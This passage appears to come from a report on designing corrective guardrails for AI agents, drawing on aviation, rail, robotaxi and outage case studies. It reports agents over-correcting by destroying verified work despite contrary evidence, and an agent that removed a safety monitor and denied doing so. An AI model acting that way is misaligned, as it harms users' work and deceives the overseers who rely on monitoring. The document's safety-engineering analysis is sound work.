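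Across 14 models, the over-correction rate ranged from 12.50% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. The weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then did the damage. Stronger models did less damage, but they often did it after finding evidence that they shouldn't, as in about 59% of the runs that Claude Opus 5 damaged. Asking an agent to review the evidence before a repair is therefore not enough if the agent can ignore what it finds.

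Mao and colleagues then tested three safeguards on GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3. The *evidence rule* is an instruction to present new, checkable evidence before deleting or reversing verified work. The *irreversible-action gate* enforces a similar requirement in the software that runs the agent. The software blocks a destructive action until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms a second time. The *live-signal gate* works the same way but turns on only when the recent conversation looks like a false confession or a failure to use evidence.

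| Safeguard | False confession rate | Over-correction rate | Reduction in over-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.39% | 41.89% | |
| Evidence rule | 17.26% | 13.15% | 69% |
| Irreversible-action gate | 23.11% | 11.91% | 72% |
| Live-signal gate | 18.53% | 10.82% | 74% |

The irreversible-action gate left more false confessions than the evidence rule but slightly less damage, since it can stop an agent that has already accepted the blame. The simple gate is a good starting point for a guardrail that makes repairs, because it doesn't need a second monitor to recognise a confession and did almost as well as the gate that had one.

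The study does not measure the downside of these safeguards. Every accusation in it was false, so an agent that never repaired anything would have a perfect over-correction rate. A real gate would also delay some necessary repairs, and whether it was worthwhile would depend on how often that happened. The researchers suggest testing justified accusations next.

### A repair based on a wrong picture

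On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to the company Cruise. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what the taxi did next, in an analysis that Cruise (2024) made public:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
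| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The software was designed to make the scene safer. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), it either pulled out of traffic or stayed put, depending on features of the collision such as its location and severity. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, but the laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg just before the impact, so the software wrongly placed her beside the taxi and began to pull over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not register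 that it had arrived.

The fault was an incorrect assessment of the situation. Pulling over after a minor bump is a reasonable repair, since a stationary car can block traffic or cause another crash. Here, staying where it first stopped was much safer for the taxi than moving at all, and the emergency crew who arrived later asked Cruise not to move it.

Some of the taxi's own data contradicted the software's estimate of where the pedestrian was. A side camera showed her legs throughout, and the taxi had been tracking her before the crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that after a collision a car should locate every pedestrian, including any underneath it, before it moves again. He also recommends waiting briefly for remote staff. Cruise's staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. The wheel sensors eventually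 stopped it because they did not depend on the software's estimate of the pedestrian's location. Without that stop, the taxi could have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and said the new version would have kept the taxi stationary. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving is unlikely to find a fault that rare.

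### A repair that kept triggering itself

An automatic repair system took Facebook down for about two and a half hours on 23 September 2010, its worst outage in more than four years. *Technical Details of Facebook Outage* (Miller, 2010) attributes the company's published explanation (Facebook, 2010) to Facebook's Robert Johnson.

Facebook's servers kept copies of configuration values, the settings that control how the site works, in a fast temporary store called a cache. When a server found an invalid value there, it deleted the copy and fetched a fresh one from a database. This worked well if only the copy was wrong. That day, someone changed the original in the database to a value that the servers treated as invalid, so fetching it again could not help:

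1. Every server found the value invalid and asked the databases for a replacement.
2. Hundreds of thousands of requests a second overwhelmed the databases, which began returning errors.
3. The servers treated each error as another invalid value and deleted the copy in the cache.
4. With the copy gone, they had to ask the databases again.

Facebook corrected the original value, but the outage continued because the requests were now causing errors that led to more requests. Engineers had to turn off the whole site so the databases could recover, then let users back slowly. They also switched off the repair system.

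A small calculation shows why correcting the value wasn't enough. Let p be the chance that a repair fails and k the number of new repairs that each failure triggers. One repair then leads, on average, to this many attempts in total:

1 + pk + (pk)² + (pk)³ + …

If pk is below 1, the total is 1 / (1 − pk). With k = 2 and p = 10%, the total is 1.25 and the repairs eventually stop. With k = 2 and p = 60%, each round is 20% larger than the last and the repairs never end. In an overloaded system, p depends on the number of repairs already under way, so it stays high after the original fault is gone, until something reduces the number of requests.

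Facebook's servers couldn't distinguish a wrong value from one they had been unable to check. A guardrail for AI agents could make the same mistake if it treated a status check that couldn't be completed as proof of damage. It might then restart a healthy service, cause more status checks to fail, and restart other services too.

### Limits on automatic repair

Before repairing damage, a guardrail should confirm it with a source that could not be wrong for the same reason. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the monitor raised 95 genuine alarms and 198 false ones. Suppose a second, independent check confirms 90% of the genuine alarms and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. The guardrail would then repair about 86 real incidents and make about 10 needless repairs. A second check that reads the same faulty log might confirm all 198 false alarms. For a suspected double payment, the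 agent's own account of what it did is poor confirmation, and the bank's record is much better.

Confirmation takes time, and the damage may spread in the meantime. The guardrail can often contain the problem first, by suspending a key or pausing an account, and then look for confirmation before doing anything harder to reverse. Containment can therefore go ahead on weaker evidence than a rollback or a deletion, provided the pause itself is safe. The roughly 10 genuine incidents that the second check failed to confirm would stay contained until a person reviewed them.

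The guardrail also needs a limit on how many repairs it makes and how much each one can change. The limit has to apply to all copies of the guardrail combined. At Facebook, each server's request was sensible on its own, but the total caused harm. If a guardrail finds 5,000 "corrupted" records at once, the cause is more likely a change in format than 5,000 separate accidents, so the guardrail should repair a few, check the results and ask a person about the rest. This delays recovery when the damage really is widespread, but keeps one wrong rule from damaging every record.

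Saving the current state before a repair makes a mistaken repair reversible. The saved copy should include the apparent damage, because the guardrail may have misidentified it and investigators will want to see it. STRATUS, a system that *POLAR* describes, takes a checkpoint before each repair and has a separate agent that can undo it. In AIR's example, the guardrail could move the exposed file to a locked folder instead of deleting it, in case it is the only good copy. A physical repair like the taxi's has no checkpoint to return to, which is a reason to require stronger evidence before making one.

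If a repair fails, the guardrail should stop after that one attempt, keep the damage contained and call a person. Trying again made sense for the blocked tool calls discussed earlier, because none of them had run. A failed repair may already have changed something. For example, a refund request that received no reply may still have gone through. The failure is also a sign that the guardrail has misunderstood the problem, in which case another attempt will probably fail too. Some failures are only brief network faults, and stopping then calls a person unnecessarily. A designer can allow a retry for those if it counts towards the shared limit and repeating the repair has no further effect, as when setting a price to $20 twice.

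## Deciding who has the final say

A guardrail that stops after one failed repair and calls a person puts that person in charge, but it is less clear who is in charge while a correction is still under way. For example, a car may brake while the driver is pressing the accelerator, or a guardrail may redirect a payment that an accountant has just approved. *Authority* is the right to decide which action goes ahead in such a disagreement, and designers have to assign it in advance.

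### The case for human authority

The traditional answer in aviation is that the human has the final say. Charles Billings defended this principle in a 1997 book on aircraft automation, and other researchers have applied it to cars. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, summarises the reasoning: the human bears the ultimate responsibility for safety and therefore must be in command. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

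1. The person in charge, such as a pilot or driver, answers for the system's safety.
2. Nobody can fairly answer for an outcome they had no power to change.
3. Automation can misjudge a situation, so someone has to be able to overrule it.
4. The person in charge must therefore have the power to overrule the automation.

Traffic law contains the same idea. Under the international Convention on Road Traffic, drivers must have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which government, industry and universities have run since 1991, turned this principle into design guidelines. Under two of these guidelines, a system should act in line with the driver's intent, and the driver should be able to override it while it is operating.

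A warning fits the principle because the driver decides how to respond, but Inagaki acknowledges that automatic braking doesn't quite fit, since the driver doesn't decide when the car takes over.

The last step of the argument is its weak point, because the power to overrule automation helps only if the person can use it. A driver who has fainted, for example, cannot overrule the automatic brakes.

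### When people can't use their authority

Inagaki objects that a driver may have too little time to respond to a warning, may be distracted, or may ignore the warning because of a reasonable but wrong guess about its meaning. In such cases, Inagaki argues, the system may automatically take authority from the driver to do what the driver has failed to do or to stop what the driver is doing wrong.

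Military crash records support this. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how Pete Mapes, a US Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed accidents in fighter and attack aircraft. The pilots had final authority over their aircraft, but Mapes found that most of the deaths happened because they reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

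Automation can itself make people slower to react. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, put 20 students in a driving simulator with a cruise control that followed the car ahead but couldn't brake hard enough in an emergency. When the car ahead slowed sharply, the student had to brake:

| Situation | Average time to brake |
|---|---|
| No alert available | 1.62 seconds |
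| Correct alert, after a run of correct alerts | 1.29 seconds |
| Expected alert failed to sound | 2.63 seconds |

The alert helped while it worked, but when it failed, the students took about a second longer to brake than they had before they had an alert. A car at 60 km/h covers 17 metres in that second. When the alert failed again on the next trial for ten of the students, they braked in 1.73 seconds, so they had become watchful. But the students' trust in the alert soon recovered, and the researchers warn against assuming that one failure keeps drivers vigilant. They see this as a reason to include a technological backup.

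The same result can support the opposite conclusion, because if people come to depend on alerts, they may depend even more on a system that acts for them. Inagaki reports that Japanese regulators worried about this with emergency braking, and that manufacturers therefore limited it to reducing the damage from a collision rather than preventing it.

Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely too heavily on a system that acts only in emergencies. They rarely see it work, so they have little chance to build trust. It operates for a few seconds, so relying on it frees no time for anything else. If it fails, they have no time to step in. The students in the simulator had heard seven correct alerts in a row, one every few minutes, far more than an ordinary driver would hear.

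A guardrail for an AI agent may resemble the simulator more than emergency braking. If it corrects the agent several times a day, the operator often sees it succeed and can spend the time saved by not checking on other work. Overreliance is therefore a stronger objection to frequent corrections of an AI agent than to a car's emergency brakes.

#### Acting and announcing at once

A designer can take away someone's veto without leaving them uninformed. Inagaki and colleagues compare several ways for the cruise control to handle an emergency. It can warn the driver, wait two seconds and then brake if the driver hasn't, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation. At 60 km/h, the car travels 33 metres during that wait. It can brake first and tell the driver some seconds later, which is level 7 and may leave the driver confused about what the car is doing. Or it can brake and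 sound the alert at the same time.

The original scale did not include this last option, so Inagaki and colleagues call it level 6.5. It is as fast as level 7, and the driver knows at once what is happening. A guardrail that finds a leaked password could likewise cancel it and message the operator in the same second. The operator cannot veto the cancellation but can start checking immediately and issue a new password if the alarm was false.

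### Who answers for the harm

Suppose a car's automatic brakes mistake a shadow for a pedestrian, and the lorry behind runs into the car. The car's driver could not have prevented the braking. If nobody can fairly be made to answer for an outcome they had no power to change, then *responsibility*, the duty to answer for an outcome, falls on people who had that power, such as the engineers who set the brakes' sensitivity or the company that sold the car, rather than on the driver.

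Authority and responsibility are easy to confuse because they usually belong to the same person. A correction that nobody can stop separates them in time. The guardrail decides at the moment of danger, but a machine can't answer for anything, so responsibility goes back to whoever decided earlier how it would behave. The same reasoning gives different answers for different designs:

| Design | Who decides at the time | Who can fairly answer for a wrong decision |
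|---|---|---|
| Warning | The operator | The operator, unless the warning was misleading or came too late |
| Soft protection, which resists but yields | The operator, with some effort | The operator if there was time to understand and push through, otherwise the guardrail's makers |
| Hard protection, which doesn't yield | The guardrail | Whoever designed it, approved it or chose its settings |

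These answers concern fairness, and a court may reach different ones. Where the law requires drivers to be in control at all times, they may be liable for braking they couldn't prevent. Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project set up a task force in December 2009 to examine the division of authority and responsibility, including its legal aspects.

In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while making a correction that nobody could stop. Remote staff connected too late to prevent the manoeuvre, so the company has to answer for it.

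An override that an operator has no realistic chance to use can shift blame to the operator without giving them control. Suppose a guardrail gives an operator two seconds to object to a redirected payment, then records the payment as "approved by operator" when no objection arrives. The record makes the operator look responsible for the guardrail's decision. An accurate log would show that the guardrail acted and nobody responded.

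Responsibility is easier to assign when a person has written the remedy. A company using AgentSpec's rules can find out who wrote and approved the rule that redirected a payment. With a trained fallback policy such as ReGuard's, no individual chose the action, so the company should name someone in advance to answer for the policy as a whole. That person also needs the power to change the policy or switch it off. Otherwise, the company would be holding them responsible for something they can't control.

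### Hard and soft protection

If a driver starts to change lanes with another car in the blind spot, soft protection only makes the steering wheel harder to turn, while hard protection cancels the driver's steering.

*Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared these two designs with a warning sound in a driving simulator. Hard protection prevented collisions more effectively than soft protection, and drivers found it as acceptable as soft protection and the warning sound.

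Inagaki and Sheridan's equations predict the safety result, since soft protection fails whenever the driver overrides it. The acceptance result is more surprising, because a year earlier Inagaki had written that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection to hard, even though it may let some of their errors through.

The type of error may explain part of the difference. Drivers should resent a blocked lane change more than automatic braking, because the block contradicts a decision they are already carrying out, while the braking responds to a danger they haven't noticed. But a blind spot is an unusual case, since the car detects something the driver can't see. A driver who then looks over and sees another car will probably agree with the block. If the car had instead judged a visible gap too small, the driver might still think the gap was big enough.

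Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, studied automation that can take over decisions when time is short. They modelled trust as carrying over from one moment to the next, with each event raising or lowering it. Trust fell when the automation made a mistake and when people disagreed with it, even if the automation was right.

Itoh and colleagues then looked at cases where the automation acted and people couldn't intervene. Trust did not decline when the automation was completely reliable, but people tended to lower their ratings when it was highly but not entirely reliable. The researchers conclude that people need good awareness of the situation to accept such automation.

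Together, these results tentatively suggest that people accept being overruled when they can see that the system was right. But a needless block in a simulator has no consequences for the driver, and people may be less forgiving when one makes them miss a motorway exit.

No guardrail is completely reliable. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions by an AI agent, about two in three alarms were false. If a guardrail that inaccurate imposed its corrections on people, they would soon stop trusting it, so soft protection is the better default for correcting people. Hard protection is justified when the monitor is almost always right and the harm would arrive before the person could judge whether to push through.

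Designers should also be more reluctant to use hard protection if wrongly overruling someone could do serious harm. In the Philadelphia trial, a drug alert delayed necessary treatment. With soft protection, the clinician might have been able to type a reason and get the drug at once.

### Taking over at the last instant

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US Air Force F-16 fighters overrides pilots in a way that gives them little to object to. It predicts the aircraft's path from satellite positioning and compares that path with a digital terrain map. According to Shapiro, it first prompts the pilot to pull away from the ground. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, starts a climb at five times the force of gravity and then returns control.

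The system has to meet three requirements, in order of priority:

1. *Do no harm.* It must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create another danger.
2. *Do not interfere.* It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, uses weapons or flies in close formation, and act only when a collision would otherwise happen.
3. *Prevent collisions.* It must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

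Preventing collisions is the collision avoidance system's lowest priority because its designers would rather fail to prevent an occasional crash than cause one or disrupt ordinary flying. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would switch off a system that pulled up at every ridge. The first two requirements keep needless corrections rare and limit the harm they do, which matters under the earlier rule for choosing between correction and refusal.

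The timing of a takeover matters as much as the ranking of who has authority. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, describes it as starting a recovery "at the last instant". By then, a conscious pilot who had seen the ground coming would already be pulling up, so a pilot who isn't is probably unaware of the danger or unable to act. Taking over this late avoids most disputes about authority, because almost the only option it removes is flying into the ground.

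Waiting that long is safe only if the manoeuvre almost never fails. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If the tests were representative of real emergencies, the failure rate is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence.

The takeover is also brief, since the system needs authority only while the pilot can't use it. Shapiro describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G and fell from over three miles up to under 4,400 feet before the system levelled the aircraft. The student survived. Popular Science reports that in two recoveries in 2020, the pilots came round during the climb and helped to complete it.

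Auto GCAS falls between hard and soft protection. Defence Blog notes that pilots can override it, but after the flight tests described earlier, the engineers restricted what a pilot can do with the stick during a recovery.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force originally predicted that the system would save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life. The saves are convincing because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has almost no other way to survive. A full comparison of losses would also need the number of needless recoveries.

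The three ranked requirements would suit a guardrail for an AI agent almost unchanged. The guardrail should first avoid making things worse, then avoid disrupting legitimate work, and only then prevent as much harm as it can. The timing is harder to carry over. An aircraft's distance from the ground sets a clear deadline for the system to act, but when an agent is reorganising a company's files, there is no obvious last moment to step in. Waiting until the last moment to take over therefore makes sense mainly for tasks with a fixed deadline.

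### Overruling an AI agent

People resist hard protection largely because they have an interest in making their own decisions. A driver who wants to change lanes has a reason to object to being stopped, even if other reasons outweigh it. An AI agent has no comparable claim. Any authority it has comes from the operator who gave it the task, and the operator can give the guardrail more authority than the agent. The agent also isn't held accountable for its actions, so the argument that whoever is responsible for an outcome must control it doesn't apply.

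The people behind the agent still have a claim to the final say. If the agent picked the wrong Bob from the contact list, a guardrail that stops the $100 transfer overrules only the agent. If the user chose that Bob and confirmed the amount, stopping the transfer overrules the user, and the full case for human authority applies. A guardrail therefore needs to distinguish what the user decided from what the agent filled in. It can overrule the agent's choices, but it should allow most of the user's after a warning.

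There is still a practical reason to give the agent a say, because it may have information that the guardrail lacks. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EVIACT*, tested whether an agent does better when it can ignore a guardrail's checks. Their agent repairs software faults, with checks at three points. The first narrows the search to the three most suspicious pieces of code. The second rejects changes that don't fit the existing code or don't compile into a working program. The third requires the change to pass the tests that exposed the fault before the full set of tests runs.

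In the normal version, the agent can't move on until it has passed each check, and repeated failures send it back to look for the fault elsewhere. In the advisory version, the agent receives the same results but may carry on regardless. Meng and colleagues ran both on 300 tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 68.3% | |
| Advisory checks | 72.7% | $0.034 |
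| Enforced checks | 81.0% | $0.01 |

Enforcement added 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 11.1), about two thirds of the total gain from the checks, and made each task cheaper. Counting a task as solved when most of its repeated runs succeeded, the agent solved 42 tasks only with enforced checks and 11 only with advisory ones. Some of those 11 may be luck, but in others the agent may have been right to ignore a check.

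These checks are unusually reliable. A compiler is almost never wrong about whether code compiles, so the agent gains little by disputing the result. A monitor that estimates whether an email is suspicious is wrong much more often, and enforcing its results could block more good work than it saves. Even reliable checks are incomplete. Meng and colleagues examined 100 of the accepted repairs across four sets of tasks and found that 12 passed the tests without properly fixing the fault.

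The agent wrote every repair, so the experiment also tested refusal with feedback. It is good evidence that an agent should not be able to overrule a reliable check, but it doesn't show that a guardrail's substitute action would have been better than the agent's next attempt.

Security is another reason not to give the agent the final say. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A guardrail that an agent can switch off is in effect only advisory. The agent can still send an objection to the operator, who can decide whether to overrule the guardrail.

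### Models that act on their own initiative

Many guardrails use a language model to judge danger, and some use one to choose the remedy. The model's developer has usually trained it to follow rules about when it may act without being asked. The guardrail's designer needs to know these rules, because the model may not make a correction that it classifies as unauthorised, or may make one that nobody wanted.

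OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. That leaves room for initiative, but the Spec also limits it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment".

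One of the Spec's examples is a user who wants to send an angry email they might later regret. The model can point this out and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Likewise, in the transfer to Bob, the model may ask whether the user meant the son, but it shouldn't redirect the money based on its own guess.

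KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section of the Spec under which models should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz adds that a model should report any disagreement with a decision, and that it may not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action. An agent that objects to a guardrail's correction may therefore report its objection but may not ask another agent to reverse the correction.

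Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'*, Claude can act as a "conscientious objector" and refuse harmful requests, even from Anthropic itself. Conscientious objectors decline to take part in a war, which is a much narrower freedom than trying to stop it. The constitution also sets firm limits, which commentary from the University of Oxford describes as actions Claude should refrain from. A model can respect all such limits at once by doing nothing, whereas a duty to prevent harm could require it to interfere with what other people are doing.

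The features of Anthropic's constitution described here protect the model's freedom to refuse, while the passages from OpenAI's Spec protect the person's freedom to decide after hearing the model's concerns. Mowshowitz draws a broader contrast between the Spec's rules of action and the constitution's emphasis on character. A guardrail designer can plan around rules more easily, but Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the designer has to test what the model actually does.

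Both approaches allow refusing, warning and asking. Correction is more of a problem if the model decides on it alone, but a model that cancels an exposed password is following an instruction if the operator has approved a rule such as "cancel any password that appears on a public page". The operator should write down which corrections the model may make, on which systems and up to what limit, and have it refuse and ask about everything else.

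## Showing people what the guardrail did

An operator who has approved a kind of correction in advance still needs to know when the guardrail makes one. If the guardrail blocks the $100 transfer to Bob, the user soon finds out because the task isn't finished. If it pays the son instead, the agent's task ends normally, and the user may learn of the change only when the employee asks for the money.

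Corrections are harder to follow than refusals. A refusal leaves things as they were, and the missing result gives someone a reason to look. After a correction, work continues from a state the operator didn't choose and may not know about. The operator's next instruction can then go wrong, even if it would have been sensible before the correction.

### Losing track of the mode

A *mode* is a setting that determines how a machine behaves and responds to input. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a *mode error* as an action that suits one mode but is carried out while the machine is in another. Typing a password with Caps Lock on is an everyday example. *Mode awareness* is a supervisor's ability to track what an automated system is doing and why, and to anticipate what it will do next.

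Early research on mode errors dealt with word processors and similar devices, which did nothing until the user acted. More advanced automation can change mode by itself, either because it has reached a programmed target or because it is protecting against something unsafe. People can then also make errors by doing nothing, because they don't know the mode has changed. A corrective guardrail creates this risk whenever it acts.

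A mode change that the pilot didn't expect contributed to the crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990. In OPEN DESCENT mode, the engines go to idle and the automation ignores programmed altitude limits. Pilots could enter this mode in three ways, one of which was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was already within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't realise the aircraft was that close, and so had no reason to check the display for a change of mode. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

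Sarter and Woods also asked 20 airline pilots to fly a simulated mission with events that tested their understanding of the automation. During an aborted take-off, 13 of the 20 didn't know that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, so they didn't disconnect it. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those was following the standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. Some pilots could describe the active modes afterwards, so they had the knowledge but hadn't used it during the take-off. Later in the flight, air traffic control told them to leave the automatic approach mode to avoid a collision. Fourteen pilots thought at least one inappropriate method would work, which could have delayed their response.

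The researchers designed the mission to expose confusion, so these figures don't show how often pilots lose track on ordinary flights. Most of the difficulties arose in unusual situations with little time to respond, which is also when a guardrail is likely to step in. Barshi reports in more recent writing on aviation that people who supervise automation still struggle with such surprises, so the problem isn't limited to the aircraft of the 1990s.

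Sarter and Woods trace the problem to people's wrong ideas of how the automation works and to displays that don't make clear what it is doing. Training can address the misunderstanding. British railways provide a rare measurement of how much a better display can help.

### One light for three causes

Britain's Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches certain places too fast. It works alongside the older Automatic Warning System (AWS), which sounds a horn as the train nears a signal that isn't green and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't acknowledge the horn. On the standard panel, all of these interventions set off the same flashing red light.

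The light could therefore mean that the train had passed a red signal, that it was going too fast, or that the driver had been slow to press a button. The trade magazine Rail Engineer notes that the light came on without any sound, and that drivers who had to work out the cause could conclude the equipment was faulty.

This happened at Purley station in south London on 18 August 2006. According to Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, RAIB (2007), a freight driver had stopped too close to a signal to see it, and mistook the next platform's green signal for the train's own. The train passed its red signal, and TPWS correctly stopped it. The driver had had two unexplained activations at Purley before, assumed this was another, reset the system and drove on. A passenger train leaving the next platform stopped in time to avoid a collision.

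The driver couldn't miss the braking but had to guess its cause. RAIB's report explains why such guesses tended to be wrong in the most dangerous cases. Many interventions, such as those on the approach to a speed restriction or to the buffers at the end of a platform, were technically correct but seemed unnecessary to drivers. As an invented example, if one intervention in 20 follows a passed red signal, a driver who always assumes a minor cause will be right 19 times out of 20 but wrong every time the train has passed a red signal.

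Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) tested a prototype panel in project T433. RSSB's *Development and evaluation of improvements to the TPWS to mitigate reset and continue risk* (2007) reports that the new panel raised the average share of correct diagnoses in simulation tests from 65% to 92%. The panel did not change when or how the train braked.

A clearer panel could still be worse overall if reading it distracted drivers from the track. Gibson, Halliday and colleagues (2007) therefore measured drivers' workload as well as their accuracy when they compared several versions in *A train driving simulator experiment to investigate driver fault diagnosis*. Development continued until 2009 in RSSB's *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research (T725)*. Rail Engineer describes an enhanced panel with separate indicators for a passed signal, excess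 speed and AWS. After a signal is passed at danger (a SPAD), the panel also plays an alert tone and the words "SPAD alert, contact signaller", so the driver learns both the cause and the next step.

The improvement in T433 is large, but an average over all causes could hide poor results for the rare, dangerous one. A test of a guardrail's messages should report that cause separately. Also, simulator tests can't show how well a driver would read the panel after a year without an intervention.

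Train drivers can work out what a safety system did more easily than the operator of a corrective guardrail can. TPWS always brakes, so the driver only has to work out why. A corrective guardrail might have edited a payment, cancelled a password or moved a file, so a message such as "Action modified for safety" leaves the operator to guess both what it did and why.

### A correction that kept coming back

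Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how hard a repeated correction can be to recognise. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how it worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019):

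1. A sensor on each side of the aircraft measured the angle at which the air met the wing. A high reading from either one could activate MCAS if the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up.
2. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to lower the nose.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on their control wheels.
4. If the reading was still high five seconds after they used the switches, MCAS lowered the nose again.

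On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, though the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The same false reading set off other warnings. The captain's control column shook, as it does when an aircraft is about to stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. To the pilots, one broken sensor looked like several separate problems.

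Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake, but the test reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the failed sensor or the other warnings it would trigger. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and act immediately. The NTSB found that pilots on three flights responded differently from one another and didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses.

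The third flight was the one before the Lion Air crash, with the same aircraft and fault but a different crew. That crew noticed the repeated nose-down movements, and the captain turned off the stabiliser's motor. The problem returned when the captain turned the motor back on, so the captain turned it off again and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. In the NTSB's account, the captain then told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. An automatic note that MCAS had acted repeatedly on a reading 20 degrees above the other sensor's would have given the engineer a much better lead.

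#### Turning it off did not undo it

After the Lion Air crash, the US aviation regulator ordered that the flight manual be changed to include a description of the effects of a faulty sensor and an instruction for pilots to turn off the stabiliser's motor and leave it off. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 gave a false reading and MCAS lowered the nose.

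The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser tilted nose-down, so the crew had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The data also suggest the stabiliser motor was back on about half a minute before impact, when the crew made two brief nose-up adjustments. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

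The Ethiopian crew found the right switches but got back an aircraft that was hard to fly. Disabling a guardrail likewise doesn't undo the changes it has already made, so the operator needs a list of them.

The NTSB recommended tools that help pilots identify the most urgent action when several alerts appear together. An AI agent's operator can also face several alerts at once. If a guardrail cancels a leaked password, five programs that used it may each report a failed login. The operator could spend an hour on the five faults unless the alerts include the cancellation.

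### How practice changes the response

People can learn to work with a system that corrects them, although their first encounters may go badly. In *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, Muslim and Itoh (2021) had 42 people drive in a simulator once a week for four weeks. The drivers repeatedly overtook slower cars, and in the dangerous cases another vehicle was beside them or approaching from behind.

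In the first week, the drivers drove without help. From the second week, a guardrail stiffened the steering wheel in most of the dangerous cases. If the other car was in the blind spot, the guardrail used hard protection and steered the driver's car itself. The drivers read a two-page manual before the second week's tests, had a 30-minute slide lesson before the third week's, and did 30 minutes of guided practice before the fourth week's.

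| Week | Crashes in 168 dangerous manoeuvres | Average largest steering angle (radians) | Average time to brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no guardrail | 77 | 0.10 | 1.63 seconds |
| 2, manual | 26 | 0.18 | 1.01 seconds |
| 3, lesson | 8 | 0.05 | 0.79 seconds |
| 4, guided practice | 0 | 0.04 | 0.67 seconds |

The guardrail prevented many crashes as soon as the drivers had it, but their steering got worse before it got better. Muslim and Itoh suggest that in the second week the drivers didn't yet understand the interventions, so they turned the wheel too far as the guardrail took over and gave back control.

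Even hard protection depended on the driver's cooperation, because the guardrail controlled the steering in the blind-spot cases but drivers still controlled the speed. In the second week, 9 of 42 blind-spot manoeuvres ended in a crash, but by the fourth week none did.

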